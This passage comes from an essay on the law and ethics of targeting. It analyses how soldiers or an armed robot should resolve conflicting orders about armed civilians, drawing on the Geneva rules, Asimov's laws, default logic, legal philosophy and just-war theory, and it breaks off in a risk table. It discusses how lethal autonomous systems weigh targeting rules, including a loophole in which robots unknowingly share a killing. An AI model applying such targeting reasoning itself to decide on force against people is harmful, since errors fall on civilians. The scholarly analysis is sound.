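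On 31 July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position, and American commanders must now presume that people are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* describes a new subsection on the precautions troops should take to verify their targets. The department said that its personnel could still act at "the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments, including in high-intensity wars.

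*DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls the change a mistake that, even if well intended, could endanger both groups. An article in Lawfare considers the argument that the change was small because the earlier manual came close to stating the presumption. The practical effect depends on how much information it takes to overcome the presumption, which neither the Protocol nor the new American text quantifies. If a commander thinks that a rifle alone "indicates" a fighter, the presumption will not protect the farmer.

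The presumption appears to have remained in the manual since then, but some of the institutions that support it have been weakened. Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of deliberately weakening legal safeguards by removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's civilian-protection center. The center has lost more than half of its employees and given up a database of records, and it has been building an AI assistant to speed up its work. None of this changes the legal duty, but it may leave commanders with less help in deciding who is a civilian.

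### Attack and self-defence

Soldiers who shoot an armed civilian may be attacking a lawful target or defending themselves, and the two grounds have different limits.

| Question | Attack under the law of armed conflict | Self-defence under rules of engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may soldiers shoot? | Enemy fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities | Anyone who commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent, whatever his status |
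| Must he pose an immediate threat? | No | Yes, through an actual or imminent attack |
| When must they stop? | When he surrenders, is incapacitated or regains civilian protection | When the threat ends |
| How much force may they use against him? | Disputed if they could capture him | No more than they need to stop him |

The ICRC's experts agreed that "hostile intent" is a term from rules of engagement, not from the law of armed conflict. They thought that using it to define direct participation was unhelpful or even dangerous, because rules of engagement can be stricter than the law and can cover violence unrelated to the war.

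Suppose the farmer mistakes the patrol for cattle thieves and aims his rifle at it. He is not trying to help either side, so under Melzer's tests he is not taking a direct part in hostilities. The soldiers may still shoot him if they have no other way to save their lives. If he realises his mistake and lowers the rifle, they must hold their fire. The villager, however, is still fighting when he lowers his rifle to move to a better window, so he remains a lawful target.

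Some lawyers would treat the farmer as a participant too. A man who aims at soldiers in a war looks like an attacker, and Melzer himself asks how the soldiers could reasonably perceive the act in the circumstances. They may have no way of knowing that he is worried about his cattle. The disagreement makes little difference while he is aiming, but it becomes important if he turns and runs a few seconds later.

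### Must soldiers capture a lawful target if they can?

Melzer proposes that soldiers use no more force against a lawful target than they need for a legitimate military purpose. This proposal was among the most controversial parts of the guidance. One group of experts held that soldiers may kill a lawful target only if they cannot capture him, while another insisted that the law of armed conflict contains no duty to capture rather than kill.

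Those who deny the duty can point to the treaties, which ban particular weapons and methods, such as poison and refusing to take prisoners, but do not expressly limit how much force soldiers may use against a lawful target. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence", so a person who has lost protection from attack has lost protection from such acts. Those who deny the duty can also object on practical grounds that soldiers in a large battle cannot stop to consider whether they could take each enemy alive.

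Melzer accepts that there is no general duty to capture, but he does not think that a person's lack of protection gives soldiers a right to kill him. He relies on military necessity and humanity, two principles behind the whole body of law. The British manual defines military necessity as permitting only the force required to defeat the enemy with the least expenditure of life and resources. Humanity forbids suffering and destruction that serve no military purpose. The Swiss jurist Jean Pictet similarly wrote that soldiers should capture an enemy rather than wound him, and wound him rather than kill him, if the result is the same. The Israeli court ruled in 2006 that soldiers may not attack a civilian participant if they can use a less harmful means, but that they need not attempt an arrest that would put their own lives at too great a risk.

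The two groups were closer than this suggests. Nobody at the meetings claimed that soldiers must take extra risks to save an enemy who had lost his protection, or that they may kill him when there is manifestly no military need. The remaining disagreement covers a fairly narrow set of cases, mostly in places that the soldiers already control. Melzer's example is an unarmed civilian transmitting targeting information to an attacking air force from a restaurant. He is probably a lawful target, but if the side under attack firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to walk in and arrest him.

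### The law applied to the five people

The patrol may not attack the farmer. Carrying a rifle near his livestock is not likely to cause the required harm, and it is not designed to help a party to the conflict. The soldiers can question him and, if they have legal grounds, take his rifle, but any force they use must meet the standards of policing or self-defence. Lawyers would disagree if reliable intelligence showed that he attacks convoys at night. Under the ICRC's position, the patrol could shoot him beside his animals only if he had a continuous combat function in an armed group. The American and Israeli positions could also permit an attack if he was a civilian who fought repeatedly.

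The villager who is firing at the patrol is a lawful target, although he is still a civilian. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that civilians who take a direct part in hostilities keep their civilian status and lose their protection only while they participate. Because a civilian has no right to take part in the fighting, a court may try him for murder under national law after his capture, even if he shot only at soldiers. He may also have committed a war crime if he pretended to be a harmless civilian to get close enough to kill them. If he belongs to a levée en masse against an invading army, he has a combatant's immunity for lawful acts of war. Otherwise, the main dispute is over how soon he regains his protection once he stops shooting.

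The lookout may be a lawful target even though he is unarmed. Melzer is certain that a lookout in an ambush takes a direct part in hostilities. The experts discussed a civilian woman who repeatedly peeked into a building where troops had taken cover and showed the attacking forces where they were. They thought her case depended on how important the information was for a concrete military operation. The man on the roof therefore loses his protection if fighters are using his reports to attack the patrol, but not if he is telling his brother to stay indoors.

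The soldiers may not be able to hear or understand what he is saying. If they are taking accurate fire that shifts whenever they move, they have good evidence against him. If the village is quiet, their only evidence is his radio, and the presumption protects him. The dispute about capture is also sharpest here. If two soldiers can safely climb the stairs and take the radio, Melzer would probably require them to try, while the opposing experts would call that good practice but not a legal duty.

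The patrol may not attack the medic, although he is armed and belongs to the enemy's forces. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects military personnel whose only job is to care for the wounded. Under Article 22, a medical unit keeps its protection even if its staff carry weapons and use them to defend themselves or their patients. The staff must be able to fight off looters and enemies who ignore the law, because wounded soldiers cannot. Lawyers generally accept pistols and rifles for this purpose but not heavy weapons.

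The same article lets a medical unit without armed orderlies post guards or use an escort. Civilian guards may also carry weapons without becoming targets if their job is to keep out thieves. A guard who helps defend an army's ammunition store against the enemy can become a target, because he is joining in the fighting.

A medic loses his protection if he commits acts harmful to the enemy outside his humanitarian duties, for example by joining an ambush. The case is harder when a medic fires as the patrol approaches an aid post. He may defend his patients from soldiers who have come to kill them, but he may not use force to prevent the patrol from lawfully capturing the post. He might not know why the soldiers have come, and they might not know why he is shooting, but they may defend themselves in either case.

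The fifth man became hors de combat when he dropped his weapon and raised his hands. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he has to make his intention to surrender clear, which he can do by laying down his arms and raising his hands, showing a white flag or saying that he surrenders. Shouting "I surrender" while continuing to shoot does not automatically protect him. A soldier who fires just as the man's hands go up has not necessarily broken the law. Under the Rendulic Rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, a court must judge the soldier by the information reasonably available when he acted. A soldier who could see the raised hands and had time to stop does not have this defence.

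A commander cannot remove the fifth man's protection by announcing that the patrol will take no prisoners. The Hague Regulations of 1907 and customary law both ban such declarations. In March 2026 Hegseth said of American forces attacking Iran that there would be "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". According to Alaska Native News' *'No Quarter' Declaration by Pete Hegseth 'Constitutes a War Crime'*, Oona Hathaway, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, wrote that such a declaration "unequivocally violates" the law. Daniel Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, warned that it could expose Hegseth and any soldiers who carried it out to prosecution.

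### How much of the conflict remains

If the patrol reads the order to neutralise armed persons as the law requires, it has no duty to shoot the farmer for carrying a rifle, and the order no longer conflicts with the one about civilians. By the same reasoning, the medic and the surrendering fighter are not lawful targets. The lookout is a lawful target if his reports are part of an attack, even though the commander's order did not mention him.

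If "do not harm civilians" refers only to civilians who have legal protection, the patrol may shoot the villager while he is fighting. If the commander meant all civilians, his order is stricter than the law, and his two orders still conflict. He is entitled to set that stricter limit, so the soldiers cannot assume he was only restating the law. They may still be able to shoot in self-defence, but they need to ask the commander what he meant before they leave the base.

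In theory, the law clearly separates people soldiers may attack from people they may not, but soldiers still have to judge what the lookout is saying, whether the villager has stopped fighting, and how long they can keep watching before they must act. States and lawyers also disagree about some of the boundaries. Even when an attack is clearly lawful, the law usually permits it but does not require it, so whether soldiers should shoot a man they could safely spare is also a moral question.

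## Can ranking the rules or adding exceptions settle the conflict?

The law of armed conflict forbids the patrol from attacking the farmer but allows it to shoot the villager while he is firing. Both men are armed civilians, so the commander's two orders apply to them in the same way, and any method for settling the conflict must distinguish between the two men. Lawyers, logicians and engineers offer four methods: ranking the orders, adding exceptions to them, applying the tie-breakers that courts use when laws conflict, and treating both orders as defeasible, meaning that each holds unless a stronger consideration overrides it.

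### Ranking the orders

If "do not harm civilians" always takes priority, the farmer is safe, but the patrol may not shoot the villager even if he is hitting soldiers. If "neutralise armed persons" always takes priority, the patrol may shoot the villager but must also act against the farmer. Soldiers could take the farmer's rifle away, but the robot can only shoot, so it would kill him. Neither ranking gives the right answer for both men, because each applies the same order to every armed civilian.

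The commander could add a third order, to defend the patrol against attack, and put it at the top. The patrol would then shoot the villager under the top order and spare the farmer under the next one. This is an improvement and resembles how most rules of engagement treat self-defence, but it fails when a family is sheltering in the house from which the villager is shooting. In a strict ranking, a lower order matters only in choosing among actions that satisfy the higher one equally well. If a grenade through the window is the surest defence, the patrol must use it regardless of the danger to the family. If the commander instead puts the civilians first, the patrol may not shoot back at all. The law requires soldiers to compare the expected harm to the family with the advantage of stopping the villager, and a ranking cannot express a comparison of amounts.

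### Asimov's laws and their deadlocks

The best-known ranked rules for robots are Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. In their 2008 report for the US Navy, Lin and colleagues used these laws to show what can go wrong with any short list of ranked rules.

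A ranking cannot settle a conflict within a single law. Lin and colleagues point out that Asimov's robots deadlock when two people give them conflicting instructions, or when protecting one person might harm another. If the villager's bullets were hitting his neighbours, the First Law would forbid the robot both to shoot him and to stand by.

Giving the laws weights instead of strict ranks can also produce a deadlock. In Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), a man orders an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool on Mercury. His casual wording makes the order weak, and the manufacturer has strengthened the robot's drive to preserve itself. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the order and the drive balance, until another man deliberately endangers his own life and the First Law overrides both.

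Asimov and others tried to repair the First Law, but each repair created another problem. A robot could harm someone without knowing it, so Asimov limited the law to harm that the robot knows about. Lin and colleagues reply that a criminal could then divide a murder among several robots. One would place the dynamite, another would attach the cord and a third would light it, and none would know it was helping to kill someone. The clause forbidding harm through inaction creates a problem too, since a robot that had to prevent every risk might spend its time keeping people away from X-ray machines. Without the clause, a robot could start an automatic firing sequence, watch a civilian wander into the line of fire, and let the gun continue.

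Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", ranked above the others, that forbids harm to humanity as a whole. It allows a robot to kill individuals to save humanity but gives the robot no way of telling when humanity is threatened. In 1994 Roger Clarke published a longer set of laws that included a hierarchy of robots and a ban on building robots outside the laws. He admitted that serious problems remained, including how a robot would identify everyone its actions affect.

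Even with a perfect ranking, the robot would still have to recognise which law applies. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medic or surgeon holding a knife over a fallen fighter. The First Law requires the robot to stop an attacker from stabbing the fighter but to let a surgeon operate on him. To tell the two apart, the robot would need to know a great deal about context and human psychology. If it mistook a medic for an attacker, it would attack a protected person.

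Asimov's laws are unsuitable for an armed robot, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, because an army may order the robot to kill people, which the First Law forbids. To use the First Law, an army would have to add exceptions to it.

### Adding exceptions

The commander could tell the patrol not to harm civilians "unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities", and to neutralise armed persons except civilians who are not taking part. The patrol would then spare the farmer and could shoot the villager. Adding these exceptions is better than ranking the two orders, and Article 51 of Additional Protocol I has the same structure. Instead of deciding which order matters more, soldiers would have to decide what a man is doing, which they can try to do by watching him.

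But applying the exception still requires a difficult judgement. A soldier must decide whether the villager's conduct meets the three tests of direct participation and, when the villager stops firing and leaves his window, whether he is still taking part. Schieman has the same difficulty in telling his son not to hit people. He considers adding "unless it is strictly necessary", but finds that this phrase brings back the vagueness he wanted to remove.

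Exceptions also need exceptions. The exception for medics must stop applying when a medic joins an ambush, but not when he defends his patients. Other exceptions would have to cover guards at a grain store and a fighter who raises his hands with a pistol still in his holster. Lin and colleagues write that officers know they cannot ensure proper conduct with incomplete rules of engagement. They also think that nobody can anticipate every situation in a complex setting, so armies leave many choices to the soldier's best judgement.

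### Legal tie-breakers

Lawyers have three traditional maxims for conflicts between laws. The rule from the higher authority prevails over the lower (*lex superior*), the more specific rule over the more general (*lex specialis*), and the later rule over the earlier (*lex posterior*).

The maxim about higher authority protects the farmer, because the treaty forbids attacking him and a commander's order cannot override a treaty. The maxim does not settle the villager's case if the commander meant "do not harm civilians" to cover all civilians. The treaty permits soldiers to shoot the villager but does not require it, so the stricter order does not conflict with the treaty. The remaining conflict is between two orders from the same commander, and neither has higher authority.

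Following the more specific order does not settle the conflict either. A rule about penguins is more specific than a rule about birds because every penguin is a bird. But neither of the commander's orders is more specific than the other, because many armed people are not civilians and many civilians are not armed. An order about armed civilians would be more specific than both, but the commander did not give one. Following the later order does not help, because he gave both in the same briefing, and it would be strange if the farmer's life depended on which one he said second.

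The maxims are more useful for conflicts between whole bodies of law. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the human right not to be killed arbitrarily continues to apply in war, but that the law of armed conflict, as the more specific law, determines which killings in the conduct of hostilities are arbitrary. This helps a patrol that meets an enemy fighter, but if armed robbers attack the patrol, somebody must first decide whether the encounter is part of the war.

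The maxims can also conflict with one another, as when an old treaty is more specific than a newer one. A study group of the UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2006 that there is no general answer to whether specificity or date matters more, and that it depends on the context. Schieman accepts that military law is broadly hierarchical, but similarly thinks it is not always clear which guidance should take precedence, partly because different levels of authority may weigh military needs and humanitarian concerns differently.

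### Defeasible rules: a worked example

Ordinary logic treats "the patrol ought to neutralise every armed person" as true without exception, which is why the farmer leads to a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, treats such a sentence as a default, a rule to follow unless something defeats it. The philosopher John Horty developed this logic into a theory of reasons and obligations. Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, explains that a reasoner adds defaults to a set of known facts and looks for "extensions". An extension is a set of conclusions reached by following as many of the defaults as possible without contradiction.

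The example below concerns the robot, which can neutralise a person only by shooting. The letters have the same meanings as in the earlier table: A(x) means that x is armed, C(x) that x is a civilian and N(x) that the patrol neutralises x, while f is the farmer. In addition, v is the villager, P(x) means that x is taking a direct part in hostilities, and ⇒ marks a default. The robot has three defaults:

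- D1: A(x) ⇒ N(x). If x is armed, neutralise x.
- D2: C(x) ⇒ ¬N(x). If x is a civilian, do not neutralise x.
- D3: C(x) ∧ P(x) ⇒ N(x). If x is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, neutralise x.

It also knows that A(f), C(f), A(v), C(v) and P(v) are true and that P(f) is false.

| Defaults and their priority | Farmer | Villager |
|---|---|---|
| D1 and D2, no priority | Two extensions: N(f) in one, ¬N(f) in the other | Two extensions: N(v) in one, ¬N(v) in the other |
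| D1 and D2, with D1 stronger | N(f) | N(v) |
| D1 and D2, with D2 stronger | ¬N(f) | ¬N(v) |
| All three, with D3 stronger than D2 and D2 stronger than D1 | ¬N(f) | N(v) |

Without a priority, the logic produces two incompatible answers for each man. This is better than a contradiction, because the robot cannot derive a duty to shoot everybody in the village. Thomason describes a "credulous" reasoner, which picks one extension, perhaps arbitrarily, and a "sceptical" reasoner, which accepts only what all the extensions have in common. A credulous robot might therefore make an arbitrary choice to shoot the farmer. A sceptical robot would reach no conclusion about the farmer and would presumably not fire, but it would also reach no conclusion about the villager, who would still be shooting at the patrol.

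The second and third rows correspond to the two strict rankings and have the same faults. Only the last row gives the right answer for both men.

The example also shows that there is more than one way to defeat a rule. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, distinguish rebutting a reason from undercutting it. A stronger reason for the opposite conclusion rebuts the original reason, whereas an undercutting fact removes the original reason from consideration. Suppose Eric says that a distant animal is a bird. A more reliable witness who says it is not a bird rebuts his statement. Someone who says Eric cannot recognise birds undercuts it without claiming to know what the animal is.

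D3 rebuts D2 by giving the robot a reason to shoot a civilian who is fighting. The programmer could instead let P(x) undercut D2, so that participation only removes the civilian's protection. The robot would still shoot the villager, because he is armed and D1 applies to him. The two versions differ over the unarmed lookout if he is directing fire at the patrol. D3 gives the robot a duty to neutralise him, but with undercutting neither D1 nor D2 applies to him and the robot has no duty either way. Undercutting is closer to the law, which permits soldiers to attack a civilian participant but usually does not require them to.

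Nair and Horty also warn that the order in which a person settles questions can matter. The patrol needs to know whether it can disarm the farmer safely before it decides whether the two orders conflict. A badly designed robot might first conclude that it ought to obey both orders, and then infer that obeying both must be possible because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. It would then believe that it could disarm the farmer safely when it could not.

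### Where the priorities come from

The last row of the table works because somebody has put the three defaults in the right order, which the logic cannot supply by itself. Nair and Horty compare the logic of reasons with ordinary logic, which shows what follows from a set of statements without determining which of them are true. In the example, D2 outranks D1 because the law protects civilians, and D3 outranks D2 because the law suspends that protection. The programmer also has to find out what the commander meant. If the commander meant to spare all civilians, even those who are fighting, D2 should outrank D3, and self-defence would need its own default.

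An engineer can write down every priority by hand when there are only a few rules. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from six for four rules to 45 for ten, although many of these pairs will never conflict. In *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic* (1994), the computer scientist Gerhard Brewka complained that existing systems either required an engineer to state all the relevant priorities or relied on specificity alone. He proposed a logic in which the system could reason about priorities. Horty's book contains a theory with the same aim. An engineer could use such a system to encode the legal maxims as defaults about which other defaults should prevail. When two maxims conflict, however, the system needs a priority between them, and a person eventually has to supply one.

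A robot might instead learn its defaults from experience. Thomason doubts that anyone has even the beginnings of a good theory of how this would work, because a learner must distinguish an exception to a rule from evidence that the rule is false. Suppose soldiers arrive in a valley believing that men with rifles are normally fighters. The first armed farmer they meet may look like an exception. After twenty, they should probably give up the belief, but the logic has no rule for when to do so.

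Making the robot more cautious about evidence does not necessarily make it safer. Thomason describes a paradox in which a reasoner who refuses to rely on weak defaults must accept conclusions that a less sceptical reasoner would reject. Suppose a boy of uncertain reliability tells the patrol that local herdsmen carry rifles against wolves. A robot that discards weak evidence would ignore him, and nothing would then stop it from inferring that the farmer is a fighter.

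Defeasible rules also carry a moral risk, because a new consideration can always override them. Lin and colleagues ask whether a robot's rules should be hard restraints or guidelines that it weighs against each other, and whether guidelines would allow conduct that ought to be forbidden. Schieman sees "a vast moral difference" between a ban on targeting civilians and one that holds only other things being equal. The law supports his view for civilians who are not fighting, since no military advantage justifies deliberately attacking them. A programmer can make that ban a fixed constraint that no default can override, but the robot would still have to judge who is fighting.

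### Why applying a rule takes judgement

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that no amount of careful drafting could remove the need for judgement. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he described rules as having an "open texture", meaning a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric car. Such doubts arise partly because words are general, and partly because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they want in the cases they did not imagine. When such a case arises, someone has to choose between the peace of the park and the child's enjoyment.

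"Armed" has an open texture, since it clearly covers a man with a loaded rifle but may or may not cover one with an antique gun or a sickle. So does "direct part in hostilities", as the experts' disagreement about bomb-makers shows. If Hart is right, the commander cannot avoid this problem by writing a longer order, because some of the answers it would need do not exist yet.

W. D. Ross, a Scottish philosopher, considered cases in which clear duties conflict. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed several "prima facie duties", including keeping promises, repairing wrongs, helping others and not harming them. Each is binding unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. In Nair and Horty's example, someone who has promised to meet Emma for lunch sees Max drowning in a canal on the way. Keeping the promise is a real duty, but rescuing Max matters more.

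Ross thought that the duty not to harm is usually stronger than the duty to help, but he refused to rank all the duties. In his view, people can know that a promise counts in favour of an act, but they can only form a considered opinion about which duty prevails in a particular case. An outweighed duty still matters, so if soldiers take the farmer's rifle for their own safety, they may owe him an explanation and perhaps some protection for his livestock. However, two sensible soldiers could weigh the same duties differently, and Ross gives them no method for deciding who is right.

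In "The Model of Rules" (1967), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the law contains both rules, which apply in an all-or-nothing way, and principles, which have weight and may favor one outcome without settling the case. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889. A young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statutes on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the court refused to let him have it because of the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong.

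Unlike Hart, Dworkin thought that a full statement of a rule could in theory list all its exceptions. He thought judgement was needed in applying the principles that support or limit the rules. The dispute about whether soldiers must capture the lookout if they safely can fits this account, since Melzer bases his answer on principles and not on an express rule. Hart later replied that rules and principles differ in degree, because a rule can also be overridden by a more important rule and remain valid.

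### The case for firm rules

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended rules while accepting that they sometimes produce bad results. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he explained that a rule turns a generalisation into an instruction that people follow even where the generalisation is false. For example, a restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy customers. The ban also excludes quiet dogs and does nothing about other nuisances. The owner could tell the waiters to exclude whatever is annoying, but they would have to decide what that means every time, and customers could not predict whom the waiters would admit.

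Predictability matters more in the village than in a restaurant. If the patrol never fires at a man who keeps his rifle on his shoulder, the farmer can learn how to stay alive, but he cannot prepare for a patrol whose decision depends on each soldier's sense of danger. The soldiers beside the shooter and allied patrols in the next village also need to know what he will do.

A rule can also save a tired or frightened soldier from reasoning through Melzer's tests in two seconds, because a calmer person has already done much of the reasoning. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, makes this argument for machines. He describes people as partial, biased, weak-willed, easily exhausted and unable to work out all the consequences of their principles. Programmers, however, can take their time, while colleagues check the rules for mistakes and groups with different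 interests look for bias.

Soldiers also have a personal stake in the decision. A soldier who must decide whether his own safety requires killing a stranger will find it easy to say yes, and easier still if the stranger's neighbours killed his friend last week. Schieman mentions a US Army mental health survey of soldiers returning from Iraq, which found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. A firm rule limits how much such attitudes affect what soldiers do.

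Clear rules also make it easier to hold people to account. A court can establish whether a soldier shot a man who had not fired, but it is harder to establish whether the soldier gave proper weight to everything he knew. A soldier who acted in bad faith can usually describe some fear that would have justified the shot. A commander who issues a clear rule is also easier to hold to account, because he cannot blame the soldier's judgement for a death that the rule required.

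Even if soldiers usually judge correctly, following a rule that is sometimes wrong may therefore do less harm. Suppose, for illustration, that patrols meet 1,000 armed men who have not fired, of whom 20 are about to attack, and soldiers judge 95 per cent of each group correctly. They would shoot 19 of the attackers and 49 harmless men. A ban on firing first would spare the 49 harmless men but let 19 more attackers shoot. If 200 of the men were about to attack, the ban would spare 40 harmless men but let 190 more attackers shoot. A rule that works well in a quiet area, where few armed men are about to attack, may therefore work badly on a front line.

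The main weakness of the case for firm rules is that it assumes somebody has chosen good ones. American personnel who treated every armed man of military age in Uruzgan as a combatant were following a simple and predictable rule. A bad rule produces the same mistake wherever soldiers apply it, and a machine would apply it without the doubts that might make a soldier hesitate.

### What each side concedes

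Schauer conceded that a rule worth having will sometimes require the wrong act, and he accepted that people may override it when the reasons against it are especially strong. He disagrees with Ross mainly about how often people should reconsider whether to follow a rule. Ross would have the soldier consider all the duties that bear on the case, while Schauer would have him follow the rule unless something is very clearly wrong.

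MacIntosh is enthusiastic about automation but concedes that it has limits. He distinguishes a "rote" view of law, on which officials apply unambiguous rules literally, from a "deliberation" view, on which they argue about what the rules mean and whether they apply. The rote view suits machines better. He thinks that on the deliberation view, engineers might automate only the parts of law that come close to unambiguous rules, such as parking enforcement. He accepts that even on the rote view, knowing the law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it. He also expects that perceiving a situation will be harder for machines than applying rules to a description of it.

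Those who emphasise judgement also make concessions. Hart thought that rules settle most ordinary cases without fresh deliberation, and he criticised sceptics who treated every case as doubtful. For example, the patrol clearly may not shoot a sleeping child. Schieman doubts that machines can follow the law, but has some sympathy for the view that armies only need the machines' conduct to comply with it.

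Lin and colleagues recommend a compromise for robots that combines fixed rules with learning from experience. For the foreseeable future, they would program in the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement as a substitute for a full morality. They think a robot will not need to rank conflicting rules itself in a setting so limited that designers can foresee all its options, because the designers can choose the right response to each situation beforehand. Lin and colleagues would keep a robot out of situations that its programming cannot handle. It would be hard to certify that a robot's programming can handle the village, since the right response to the lookout depends on whether he is directing fire or telling his brother to stay indoors.

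## What does moral reasoning decide that law and orders leave open?

The law of armed conflict allows the patrol to shoot the villager while he is firing, but does not require them to. The soldiers could instead take cover until he runs out of ammunition, or go around the house and capture him. The commander's order requires them to stop him but leaves the method to them. To choose among these acts, the soldiers have to ask whether the man has lost his moral right not to be attacked, how much harm is necessary, what they intend, and who should bear the risk.

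George Orwell faced a choice of this kind in the Spanish Civil War. He had a shot at an enemy soldier running along a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man had not surrendered, so Orwell could lawfully have fired, but he did not. He later wrote that a man in that state was visibly a fellow creature. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer discusses the episode in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He understands why Orwell held his fire but does not think shooting would have violated the man's rights.

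### Who is liable to attack?

Philosophers call a person liable to harm if he has lost his right against it through his own conduct, so that harming him does not wrong him. Walzer thinks soldiers on opposing sides are moral equals in this respect. In his view, a man who becomes a soldier gains the right to kill enemy soldiers and loses his own right not to be attacked, whichever side started the war. He holds soldiers responsible for how they fight but not for whether the war is just.

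The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, rejects this equality. A mugger whose victim fights back gains no right to hit the victim in self-defence, and McMahan sees no reason why war should be different. He thinks people become liable to harm through what they do as individuals, mainly by being responsible for an unjust threat. Soldiers who fight for a just cause have normally done nothing to lose their rights, so an enemy who kills them wrongs them even if he obeys every law of war. Some civilians who contribute significantly to an unjust war may be liable to certain harms.

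Both accounts protect the farmer, although one of Walzer's arguments has trouble doing so. He and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit wrote in a 2009 article that soldiers are legitimate targets because they have the capacity to injure. The farmer's rifle gives him that capacity too. They would presumably answer that they meant a capacity people have as trained members of a fighting force. McMahan's account protects the farmer more simply, because the farmer is not responsible for any threat to the patrol.

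Walzer holds that the villager has made himself a target by joining the fight, so the soldiers may shoot him whatever the war is about. The case is harder for McMahan, because his answer depends on the war. If the patrol is defending the country against an unjust attack and the villager is helping the attackers, he is liable to be killed. If the patrol belongs to an unjust invasion and he is defending his home, he has kept his rights, and the soldiers wrong him by killing him even though the law allows it.

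Suppose a boy of ten then picks up the villager's rifle. If he only holds it, he is in much the same position as the farmer. If he starts firing, Walzer's account gives the soldiers no reason to treat him differently from a man who fires, though pity may give them one. McMahan ties liability to responsibility, and a child is less responsible than an adult, particularly if adults have frightened or misled him. In an essay on child soldiers, McMahan argues that soldiers who face them should show restraint, even at some added risk to themselves. The patrol might therefore stay behind cover and shout to the boy for longer than it would to a man. It could still shoot him if nothing else would save a soldier's life.

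One objection to McMahan is that a soldier on patrol can rarely tell whether his cause is just, and nearly every soldier believes that it is. McMahan accepts this and concludes that the law should treat both sides alike even though morality does not. Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, takes a similar view. She points out that Russian soldiers in Ukraine may lawfully kill civilians as an unintended and proportionate side effect of an attack, and she calls this morally absurd because no harm is proportionate to an unjust aim. She still thinks the law has good reasons to permit it, including that it is difficult to establish which side is just and that some soldiers fight under duress or because their government has deceived them.

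McMahan also argues against Walzer that if soldiers do no wrong by fighting in an unjust war, they have little moral ground for refusing to fight in one, and governments have less reason to worry that they will refuse.

### Necessity and intention

Even a person who is liable to attack has a claim against pointless harm. Pavlischek (2010), in *Proportionality in Warfare*, cites the philosopher Sheldon Cohen for the rule that soldiers must avoid gratuitous harm to enemy combatants, because the purpose of fighting is to impose a nation's will on the enemy, not to destroy his forces. Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers must capture the lookout if they can do so safely. The moral question is easier, because killing him would achieve nothing that capturing him would not.

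Intention matters most when an attack will also harm people who are not liable. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, deals with acts that have both a good and a bad effect. In its usual form it permits such an act on four conditions:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The agent aims only at the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

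Suppose a soldier wants to throw a grenade through the villager's window, knowing that a family is sheltering inside. He is allowed to attack a man who is firing at him, and he wants only to stop the shooting. The family's deaths would not help him do that, since the grenade would work just as well if they were not there. The doctrine of double effect would then permit the grenade only if stopping the villager is important enough to justify their deaths. If the soldier instead shot one of the family to make the villager give up, he would be using that death as a means, and the doctrine would forbid it however many soldiers it saved.

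Walzer thinks the doctrine is too lenient, because soldiers can satisfy it just by not wanting the family to die. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he argues that they must also intend to keep civilians from harm, and must show this by taking precautions, even at some risk to themselves. Margalit and Walzer apply the idea to soldiers under fire from a rooftop. They say the soldiers should try to get close enough to find out who is inside, or to aim at the gunmen, rather than pull back and call for artillery that may destroy the building.

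### How much risk?

Walzer's best-known example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards worried that there might be civilians inside, so he shouted a warning first, even though this gave any Germans a chance to come out shooting. Walzer thinks we should expect this of a soldier rather than regard it as heroism.

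The philosopher David Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, uses the case to ask how much risk soldiers should take to protect civilians. He uses the risk transfer ratio, which is the extra risk civilians face when soldiers choose the safer tactic for themselves, divided by the risk the soldiers avoid. He assumes that a grenade thrown without warning is certain to kill or injure any civilians in the cellar, that a warning saves them all, and that Richards has a 50 per cent chance of injury if he gives a warning and there are Germans in the cellar.

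If one occupied cellar in ten contains Germans, a warning gives Richards a 5 per cent chance of injury. Luban compares this with certain harm to a civilian in the cellar and gets a ratio of 20 to 1. But Richards does not know who is inside, so the risk to civilians should be counted as 90 per cent, which makes the ratio 18 to 1. The correction matters more as Germans become more likely. If a proportion *p* of the cellars contain Germans, the corrected ratio is (1 − *p*) ÷ 0.5*p*.

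| Occupied cellars with Germans | Risk to Richards if he warns | Risk to civilians if he does not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90% | 18 |
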